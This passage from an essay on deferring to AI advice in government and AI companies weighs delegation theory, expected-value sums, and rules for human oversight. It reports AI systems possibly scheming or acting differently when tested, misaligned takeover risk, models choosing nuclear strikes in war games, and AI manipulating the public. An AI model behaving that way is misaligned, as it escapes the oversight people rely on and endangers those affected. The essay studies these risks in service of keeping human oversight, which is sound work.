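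He hopes that a good enough system, even if it has small faults at first, would make its successors better aligned and wiser, so that the faults shrink instead of growing. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it is to achieve. He would also defer only to systems slightly more capable than the minimum the work requires, because he expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He thinks a good initial system would probably have over a 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. That figure is his personal judgement and is not based on an experiment.

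Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody else has dealt with scheming and that systems do not behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. He acknowledges that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. AISI's later results make the second assumption hard to accept for current models. He also warns that the qualities he wants may be easier to improve than to measure, in which case neither people nor the AI systems could tell when those qualities had improved enough.

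A department can ask for much less evidence if it defers to the system on one task at a time. Suppose the filter system has found nearly all the relevant studies in 30 old reviews and has reported every file that officials secretly removed. The minister could then reasonably rely on its literature search and its account of missing data. But these tests don't measure how well it judges whether a study of one virus applies to another, so she should leave that question to her epidemiologists.

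## When to act on a result that cannot be verified

Suppose the minister has made all the checks she has time for and thinks the filter analysis is 90% likely to be right. Whether she should act depends on how bad the other 10% would be. If acting gains 10 (in millions, say) when the analysis is right and loses 50 when it is wrong, acting is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4

compared with 0 for doing nothing. A further check that costs 2, catches 60% of errors and passes every correct result would raise this to

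0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 − 2 = +5

so she should pay for the check and buy the filters if the analysis passes.

Now suppose she would have to cancel a vaccine order to pay for the filters, so a mistake would lose 200. Acting is then worth −11 without the check and −1 with it, so doing nothing is better than either. With these figures, checking before acting is the best choice if a mistake would lose between about 33 and 175. Above 175, doing nothing is better.

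She does not need to know the 90% exactly. Without a check, acting is worthwhile if the probability that the analysis is right exceeds loss ÷ (loss + gain). With a gain of 10, that threshold is 83% for a loss of 50 and 95% for a loss of 200. A laboratory head who could gain 10 and lose 10,000 would need a probability above 99.9%, far higher than a record of a few past releases can support.

### Waiting, trying and undoing

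If the minister does nothing this month, she can still act later. Suppose her scientists' own study would settle the question by spring, but by then she would have missed the first of the two winters and so half the benefit. Waiting would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, however bad a mistake would be.

| Choice | Value if a mistake loses 50 | Value if a mistake loses 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | +4 | −11 |
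| Check, then act if the analysis passes | +5 | −1 |
| Wait for the study | +4.5 | +4.5 |

The quick check is the best choice in the first case, and waiting is the best in the second. If the delay removed 80% of the benefit, waiting would be worth only 1.8, making it the worst of the three choices in the first case but still the best in the second.

A smaller version of the school lottery would let her act and learn at the same time, with filters in a tenth of schools this winter and, if they work, in the rest next winter. A mistake that would lose 200 across the whole country would lose only 20 in the trial. If the trial gives a clear answer, it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4.5) − 0.1 × 20, or about +3, because she can stop if the filters don't work. If she learned nothing from it, fitting filters in a tenth of schools would be worth −1.1, a tenth of the value of fitting them everywhere now.

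She could also make the purchase easier to undo. If the supplier agreed to take back filters that don't work, a mistake might lose 40 instead of 200, and acting now would be worth +5. But that assumes somebody notices the mistake. If her department would notice only half the time, the value falls to −3, so a right to return the filters is worth little without a plan for measuring whether they work.

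All these calculations compare acting with a baseline of 0, which assumes nothing gets worse in the meantime. If every alternative were worth −15, acting at −11 would be the best choice. Much of the dispute over when to defer to AI systems is about what this baseline should be.

### Why an adviser with different aims can tell you less

The minister can't do such sums for fifty analyses a day. For most of them, she will have to either rely on the AI system's advice or let it decide. Economists have studied both options in cases where the adviser is human.

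Suppose an adviser knows the right amount to spend on school health, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million. The minister wants to spend that amount, the adviser always wants her to spend 12 million more, and both know this. She can't take an exact figure from him at face value, because he would add 12 million to it. If she subtracted 12 million, he would add 24 million.

But she can believe a vague report. Suppose he says only "low" (below 26 million) or "high" (above it), and she responds by spending the middle of that range, 13 million or 63 million. If the right amount is 20 million, he would like her to spend 32 million. That is closer to 13 million than to 63 million, so he truthfully says "low". If the right amount is exactly 26 million, he would like her to spend 38 million, which is halfway between the two, so he has no preference. Dividing the range more finely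 would give him a reason to lie.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that this pattern is general. Under standard assumptions, a better-informed adviser with different aims in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. In the spending example, the number of different reports he can credibly make is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where b is the gap between their aims as a share of the whole range. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which applies the model to language models, this allows seven reports when the gap is 1% of the range, four at 4%, three at 8% and two at 12%. By the formula, from 25% upwards he can tell her nothing.

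*Truthful AI Advisors* argues that the model suits AI advice because an AI adviser usually answers after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit beforehand to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. However, the model assumes a fully rational adviser. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) instead use a learning algorithm that adjusts its messages according to the rewards they bring. When its aims differ from the decision-maker's, its behaviour never settles, but its messages stay highly informative and payoffs are higher than in any stable outcome of the original model. This is encouraging for advice on small, recurring decisions, but less relevant to one-off decisions such as a minister's response to a new virus.

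She might do better to let the adviser decide. With a gap of 12 million, her spending is typically off by about 19 million if she acts on his "low" or "high", but always off by 12 million if she gives him the budget. In this example, delegating remains better until the gap reaches about 29 million. Beyond that, she should ignore him and spend 50 million.

### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A subordinate with more real authority will show more initiative, but the superior loses control. Overload and urgency are among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, so a minister with fifty analyses to read and a deadline this month may sign every order herself and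 still have little control over what is decided.

A system can also influence a leader through the options it shows her. If it considers 20 ways to reduce infections and presents three, she chooses freely among the three but never learns about the other 17. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the economics of delegation to AI decision support, warns that a system gains this kind of influence when it selects the options and frames the trade-offs. It also cites earlier work that proposes competing advocates as a remedy. Like debate between AI systems, this works less well if both sides overlook the same options.

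### Delegating to a system with the wrong aims

In the spending example, the minister knew exactly how far the adviser's aims differed from hers, but nobody knows this about an AI system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when a person (the principal) who is unsure of an agent's beliefs, aims and reach (the options open to it) should let the agent decide.

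They start with universal delegation, where the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing herself, whatever the decision. If the two share the same aims, a 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues says that this holds exactly when she totally trusts the agent. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

her expectation of X, given that the agent expects at least t ≥ t

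If the minister learned that the system expected filters to prevent at least 20% of infections, she would have to expect them to prevent at least 20% too. The same would apply to every other quantity.

Herrmann and colleagues then prove a theorem for agents whose aims may differ from the principal's. It assumes that both choose whatever has the best average outcome by their own standards, and it has four further conditions:

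- Clarity: the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims.
- Stochastic choice: when the agent is indifferent between two options, it might pick either.
- Richness: the available options include every combination of two others, such as "buy filters if the virus spreads in classrooms, and otherwise buy tests".
- Constant acts: there are two outcomes, one of which the principal prefers, and for each there is an option that guarantees it.

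Under these conditions, universal delegation is rational if and only if the agent strictly prefers one option to another whenever she would strictly prefer it after learning the agent's beliefs and aims. It follows that if she learns that the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must think the first at least as likely as the second.

The proof shows that a single possible disagreement is enough to create a decision the minister should not delegate. Suppose the system might have aims that would lead it to buy tests when the minister, knowing those aims, would buy filters. Richness implies that she could face a choice between filters and tests that matters only if the system has those aims. She would expect a worse result from delegating that choice, so she cannot rationally delegate everything.

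The theorem is strict because it covers every possible decision, and a minister can delegate far fewer. Herrmann and colleagues give an example with a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent's forecast is always 60% or 40%, but it is underconfident, because it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys only winning tickets. If it costs 90 cents, the agent never buys one, even after a 60% forecast, when the principal would want it to buy. She still loses nothing by delegating, since she would not have bought a 90-cent ticket on her own information.

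Delegation can also make sense when the aims differ, though the margin can be narrow, as one of the paper's examples shows. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut. Bob, who is more cautious about large sums, can first rule out one amount that is not in the box, and he charges $50 if he opens it. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate. But the payoffs in their December 2025 appendix average a loss of about $2, so by that simpler measure she should keep the box shut. At a fee of $20, she would gain about $13 on average by delegating, which supports their general point.

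The range of options a decision-maker has can matter more than their accuracy or aims. In another example, Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open the same three plus two better ones. With identical judgement, he averages 1.9 per box and she averages 0.67, so she would gain by having him choose for her even if he charged her 1. An AI system might likewise find options that no official would have thought of. But some of those options, such as manipulating the public, could be much worse than anything officials could do.

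Herrmann and colleagues also simulate a principal who learns by trial and error whether to delegate. This works when decisions are small and frequent, but they point out that it works less well as the stakes rise. The results support letting a system handle a familiar kind of decision where its mistakes do little harm, but not giving it a whole department. Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge that real AI systems do not always have consistent preferences. The theorem is therefore a guide rather than a precise test.

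### Trust handoff and decision handoff

In his draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, distinguishes two kinds of handoff that people often confuse. In a trust handoff, people put an AI system in a position where it could seriously harm them, and rely on it not to. In a decision handoff, they let it make decisions in practice, even if a person signs off on them.

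People can hand over trust or decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer hands over some trust when he lets an AI system write code that could contain security holes he wouldn't notice. He also hands over decisions if he accepts every design it suggests unless it is obviously absurd. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the large-scale versions, in which AI systems could take over the world if they tried, or in practice steer society as a whole.

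He compares a decision handoff to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and he could overrule the vizier at any time. But anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the king has formal authority and the vizier has real authority.

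A department could apply the same test to itself by having officials try to predict the minister's next 50 decisions from the AI system's recommendations alone. If they get all 50 right, she may have handed the decisions over to the system, or she may have agreed with 50 good recommendations for her own reasons.

Either handoff can happen without the other. A minister might make every policy decision herself while an AI system runs the department's network security. That is a trust handoff, because the system could let an attacker in. In principle, a system could also make all the important decisions under controls so good that it could never do serious harm, but Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine.

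Trustworthiness is also not enough to justify a decision handoff. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate who would never lie to the board and would leave if dismissed might still take bigger risks than the board wants, or lead the organisation in a direction it never intended.

A reader of the draft suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings and analyses. The reader saw this as close to handing over the decisions in disguise. That seems right, and ministers are probably more likely to meet this form of handoff than any other. If everything the minister knows about classroom infections comes from the same 140 pages, she can think hard about the decision and still reach the conclusion the analysis supports. Automation bias makes this more likely, but it could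 also happen to a careful reader.

### Are the terms too vague?

Another reader objected that both terms are hard to define. A company's employees could together destroy it, and its board spends little time watching them, but people don't usually say that the board has handed over trust. Kokotajlo describes many AI systems from different companies monitoring one another as an extreme trust handoff, yet he also presents a scheme of AI watchdogs as a way to avoid a trust handoff. Both kinds of handoff are matters of degree, and without an agreed threshold nobody can show that a prediction of a trust handoff by a certain date was wrong.

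The critic also worried about people switching between meanings of "handoff". Someone could defend the claim that handoff is inevitable by pointing out that AI systems running an economy could always take over if they all coordinated, and then argue as if a reckless handoff were inevitable. He would rather discuss how much oversight and how many checks there are, and whether one AI system or many competing ones hold power. Kokotajlo replied that he was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms and asked for alternatives.

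The criticism is fair if the aim is to date a single event called handoff. The distinction still helps a decision-maker see what a "human in the loop" does and does not protect against. A person who approves each decision limits the decision handoff, but their approval does not remove any ability the system already has to disable the department's network.

### Whether to defer in a hurry

The sharpest disagreement is over what an AI company should do if its systems can do almost all of its safety research, people can't check the work, and a less careful rival is a few months behind. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that fully deferring to AI systems in a rush would be hugely risky and that getting more time would be much better. If that isn't possible, he thinks deferring is probably the best option left. He goes further than most in saying that, if time is short enough,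 it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming.

Greenblatt's argument depends on how risky the alternatives are. Suppose deferring now carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, and three more months of safety work would cut that to 20%. If the rival overtakes during those months, the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Waiting is then safer if the rival has less than a 25% chance of overtaking. These numbers are invented, and Greenblatt says he doesn't know how to estimate the real ones well. He also advises against delaying over failures that people would notice before serious harm was done. In such cases, people and AI systems can work in parallel while people compare the results.

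*AI 2040*'s alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt co-wrote, turns this into a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the company should stop scaling up its systems when they are barely capable enough to take over the work, use most of its lead to make them safe, and then deliberately hand the work over to them. The company could instead stop altogether, give away its safety research and let a rival overtake it, but the authors doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. They concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan.

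Because of that concession, the plan supports finding more time rather than rushing. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if institutions are strongly committed to preventing it and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. These are one person's judgements, but if they are even roughly right, political commitment matters far more than the month in which a company defers.

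Kokotajlo expects leaders to trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. He thinks they will let the systems automate AI research, for example, while there is still a real chance that the systems are scheming, and will keep people in the loop long past the point where they mostly slow things down. For a while, the world might run most of the risk of powerful AI without getting much of the benefit. He isn't confident about this, since his own example of the chief executive gives a good reason to withhold decision-making power even from a trustworthy system.

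The first prediction is better supported, because AI developers already use code that hardly anyone has read. The second assumes that AI systems will become better than people at both research and making decisions. Nobody can test that for decisions whose results take decades to appear.

Others reject handing trust to systems that have not earned it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's draft urges people not to treat this as reasonable just because it will probably happen, but accepts that the alternatives might be worse. A firm rule has one clear advantage over Greenblatt's case-by-case approach, which is that it doesn't depend on an estimate of the rival's chance of overtaking. The people making that estimate would work for a company that wants to win. If the true chance is 10% and they put it at 40%, the calculation above will lead them to defer when they should wait.

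The objectors also question whether the hurry is necessary. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, and estimates that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls a verified slowdown agreed between the two countries the least bad plan he knows of. The minister's deadline comes from a virus, whereas an AI company's comes mostly from other companies and governments, which can at least try to reach an agreement. Greenblatt would welcome more time too, so he and the objectors differ mainly over what to do if those companies and governments fail to agree.

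### Decisions that people may want to keep

Even if an AI adviser were perfectly reliable, people would still have to settle which decisions to make themselves. The newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reports that the US Congress has passed a law to keep people in the loop on nuclear weapons. It also reports that AI systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose to use at least tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated war games. That result is a reason to distrust those systems, and a better system might remove it. Accountability would still be a reason to leave the decision to people, because citizens can remove a president who starts a war but cannot remove an AI system in the same way.

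The same argument applies to ordinary policy. Suppose the minister knew for certain that filters would prevent 24% of infections, and that the same money could instead pay for a year of reading lessons for 50,000 children. She could not work out from any further forecast which is worth more. Parents who think she chose wrongly can question her, campaign against her and vote her party out. Even Greenblatt, who would let AI systems manage most of the dangers of AI, wants people to keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how the world should be governed.

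The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and should then make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. People have made terrible moral mistakes, and he expects them to make larger ones as technology gives them more power. He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that representative democracy is also a kind of handoff, and that on some views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them.

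The comparison with democracy is weak unless people can also vote the AI systems out. He also needs a way to tell which system has good moral judgement. He suggests surveying philosophers and building philosophy benchmarks, but answering moral questions is clearly what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task.

His own conditions for the handoff are still some way from being met. He wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a good record on lesser decisions, such as running a company. He says that Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president. So for now, even on his view, the minister should choose between the filters and the reading lessons herself.

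## Rules and institutions that keep officials able to judge

The minister can keep such decisions for herself only if her department can still tell a good analysis from a bad one when the next virus arrives. Governments and regulators have begun to write rules that might help. Most are voluntary, still in draft or not yet in force, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

### Evidence before use

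Drug companies already use AI models to support claims that a medicine is safe and effective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it has handled more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. In January 2025 it proposed a procedure for deciding when to rely on such a model. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has seven steps for companies to follow:

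1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

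In step 3, model risk depends on the model's influence (how much its evidence counts relative to other evidence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA gives two invented examples.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Role of the AI model | It alone decides who stays in hospital | It inspects every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch |
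| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a mistake | High, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction at home | High, because patients could get the wrong dose |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA wants more evidence for riskier models. For a high-risk model, it may ask how the company chose the training data and kept the test data separate, and how wide the confidence intervals are. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together, which makes sense because people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone.

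A model that falls short at step 7 may still be useful. The company can add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to reject or revise the proposed use.

If the minister's officials followed these steps, they would have to write down at step 2 that a single AI-produced analysis was the only basis for a national purchase. That alone might make them hesitate. They would then be unable to complete step 4, because they have no past outbreaks of this virus on which to test the model. The most promising remedy for them is the first, adding other evidence, and the school lottery would supply that evidence.

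The framework does not cover drug discovery or the use of AI to write a submission. It is addressed to companies, but the FDA's own staff also have an AI tool, Elsa, that can write and summarise reports. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer has left it unclear who leads the agency's AI work. In October, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still described the framework as a non-binding draft.

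The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has formally accepted an AI tool, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists judge the severity of a form of fatty liver disease from biopsy scans. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) dates the decision to 27 February 2025, after a seven-week public consultation and about four months after the agency's experts agreed on a draft. According to the EMA, it was the first such opinion on an AI-based method. The agency can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when companies apply to sell new treatments for the disease, according to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*.

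The approval covers only one tool, which assists pathologists in clinical trials for one disease. But the agency needs to examine the tool only once, instead of for every trial. A health department could approve an AI system for literature searches in the same way. It would be much harder to approve a system for forecasting epidemics, because nobody can check a forecast of next winter's infections when it is made, whereas several pathologists can read the same biopsy and compare their answers with the tool's.

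In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and this covers any AI tools the expert used. But Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin as saying that nothing in the rules squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

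A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The first version applied the standards for experts to any "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without one. After public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed this to AI and added that a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. A note to the draft suggests what the judge should consider:

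- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output;
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it;
- whether the other side knows enough about how it works to challenge it.

The minister could use this list as it stands, but the rule may never take effect. The committee decided in May not to publish the new version for comment yet, and *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts at a meeting on 15 October struggled to say where ordinary software ends and AI begins. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking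 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

Some commenters see no problem yet and think the courts can wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties are already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bellin would rely on the existing hearsay rule, which keeps out many second-hand statements. The committee doubts that this rule applies, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

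### People with the standing to object

Somebody inside an organisation has to apply such standards, sometimes against the wishes of colleagues who want to act. American bank regulators call this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, describes it as critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get things changed.

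Influence is probably the hardest of these to secure. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London staff, after adopting a new model of how much those trades could lose. The bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look safer than they were. The regulators' 2011 guidance already called for effective challenge, and specialists had reviewed the model, but under pressure to finish quickly. The model was only one cause of the losses, and one case cannot show how often such reviews succeed, but it shows that a bank can have a review procedure and still approve a bad model.

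The 2026 guidance replaced the 2011 version and is explicitly not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management makes the bank unsafe. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover an AI system that writes a 140-page analysis. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks have to work out the rules for such systems themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information on the subject, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

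Even so, a health department could borrow two ideas from the guidance. One is to keep an inventory of every model in use, which many departments would struggle to produce for their AI systems. The other is to assess models together as well as individually, checking for shared assumptions, data and methods. An inventory that recorded these would have shown the head of the AI laboratory that all ten reassuring reports relied on the same assumption.

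The British government's Aqua Book, first published in 2015, gives advice on checking the analysis behind public decisions. It followed a review of the government's models, which began after the transport department cancelled a rail franchise competition in 2012 because of mistakes in its calculations. The 2015 edition separates the jobs of commissioning an analysis, doing it and assuring its quality. The commissioner explains what decision the analysis has to support. The assurer checks that the calculations are right and that the analysis suits the question, and should check more thoroughly when more is at stake.

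AI makes it easy to merge these jobs. In one morning, an official can write the question, run the system and ask it to check its own work. In the filter case, the person who assures the analysis should at least not be the person who wrote the question, because the assurer may have to point out that the question never defined "infections".

American intelligence agencies have detailed rules on reporting uncertainty, which they introduced after wrongly concluding in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. It also gives fixed meanings to words for probability, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Analysts may not state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement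 in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Under these rules, a summary of the filter analysis might read: "It is likely that filters would prevent at least 15% of infections. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody could trace half of the cases." The minister learns much more from this than from "filters would cut infections by a quarter". But an AI system can easily produce sentences in this form, whether or not its probabilities are any good. The fixed meanings are still useful, because they let officials score the forecasts later.

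### The duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that help to decide on welfare benefits, job applications and asylum claims. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

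An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The filter analysis would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because it involves no decision about a particular person.

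Being aware of automation bias does not cure it, as the experiments on pilots and doctors suggest. Naito raises a further objection, which is that Article 14 presumes that overseers have time to examine what they approve. Suppose a department receives V results, a share p of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors. Then:

- errors found = V × p × d
- errors missed = V × p × (1 − d)

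If 10% of 100 results are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they find six and miss four. If the number of results triples and the hurried reviewers catch only 20%, they still find six but miss 24. The department would not notice the increase in missed errors, because it only knows about the errors it finds. Naito reports a surge of nearly this size at Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

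Naito also cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite never having had real control over it. An official with a legal duty of oversight but only five minutes for each case is in this position. Article 14 is still useful despite this objection, because somebody has to be able to overrule and stop a system. But regulators should also ask how many minutes overseers have for each case and what share of deliberately planted errors they catch.

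### The duty to give reasons

Public bodies in most democracies also have to explain their decisions to the people affected. American courts, for example, judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and ignore better ones that its lawyers offer later. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that agencies and courts must still defend their reasoning when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this harder.

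His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Through most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority relied on a machine-learning system to pick out claims that might be fraudulent. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why a claim had a high score. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

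There was a human in the loop, but an official who knows only that a score is high cannot tell the family what looks suspicious about their claim, or notice that the score partly reflects a second passport. A duty to give a specific reason for each investigation might have exposed this early. It would not have prevented all of the harm, because officials and judges also applied a repayment rule for which they could give a reason, though a bad one. Under that rule, the tax authority made families repay a whole year's benefits over small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019.

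The minister should therefore be able to defend buying the filters without mentioning the AI system. She could tell parliament that filters prevented 40% of classroom infections in a published study, that her department could trace only half of the infections, and that 60% of those it traced happened in classrooms. Members of parliament could question each of these statements, but if she just said that the system recommended filters, they could question only the system.

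AI also makes it easier to fake compliance with this duty. A language model can write a fluent justification for any decision, including one that officials made for other reasons or never thought about. It would help if officials had to write down their reasons before deciding and then answer questions about them in person, as in the comprehension audits that researchers have proposed for AI companies.

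### Permission in stages

Officials can also let a system do more as it proves reliable. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

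These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system got 1% of prescriptions wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no mistakes, but less than a 1% chance that the first 500 contained none. If it got one in 1,000 wrong, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 contained none. The weekly sample is also slow to reveal a new problem. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would need 15 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake of a kind that affects 1% of patients. These calculations assume that physicians recognise every mistake they see.

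Acne is well suited to this approach. A physician can judge a prescription in minutes, and most patients know within a few months whether a treatment is working. If it causes a rash, they can stop using it. Many patients also have similar problems, so evidence builds up quickly.

Decisions about new epidemics are too rare for this, and reviewers might never learn which were right, so they would have no good grounds to relax their supervision. The minister could base the stages on possible harm instead, starting with the trial in a tenth of schools. She could also use Utah's method for frequent tasks within the analysis, such as finding relevant studies or extracting figures from them, and leave the final judgement to people.

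In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) suggested a related approach to medical devices that use generative AI. It would assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmark tests and then in clinical use, and would monitor the device after approval. Unlike with doctors, however, a supplier can replace the model overnight. The FDA's framework for drug companies calls for retesting when a change affects a model's performance. Permission in stages needs the same rule, because otherwise a system could keep the permissions it gained with an earlier model.

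### Staying able to work without the system

All of these rules need people who know the subject, and people can lose skills they stop using. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without the tool. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop.

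A department can guard against this by having its analysts do some work unaided. Suppose an analysis takes ten days by hand and one day with AI. A department that produces 100 a year with AI needs 100 working days. If its analysts also did five of them by hand, without first seeing the system's answers, it would need 150. That is a lot of extra work, but it would also let the department compare the system with people on its own questions.

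In-house experts are expensive too, but checking a few important decisions can justify the cost. In the earlier example, where a mistake would lose 50 million, a check that caught 60% of errors was worth 3 million before its own cost. Two such checks a year would cover a team that costs 6 million. Consultants can supply some of this expertise, but somebody in the department still has to know enough to judge their work.

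Consultants also use AI, as the invented references in Deloitte's reports showed. A contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose which system did which parts of the work, and who checked them. The department also needs the prompts, code and data, any analyses the supplier discarded, and notice before the supplier changes models. Suppliers may refuse some of this as commercially sensitive. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks that can't get a vendor's code or data should still learn how the model works and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes.

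Governments are not very open about their own use of AI either. AlgorithmWatch asked Germany's digital ministry what its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had typed into chatbots (*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*). The ministry replied that he had not used any as minister, although he had told a newspaper that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. The British government released seven questions that the technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, but rejected requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

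Small changes to a prompt can alter the advice. AlgorithmWatch tested language models with questions officials might ask, and told them which politician the answer was for. In one case, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer about which policy the evidence best supported, although the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. The test was small and other swaps made no such difference, but the result is a good reason to attach the prompts to every analysis. If the minister sees that her officials told the system she favours filters, she can have them ask again without mentioning her preference.

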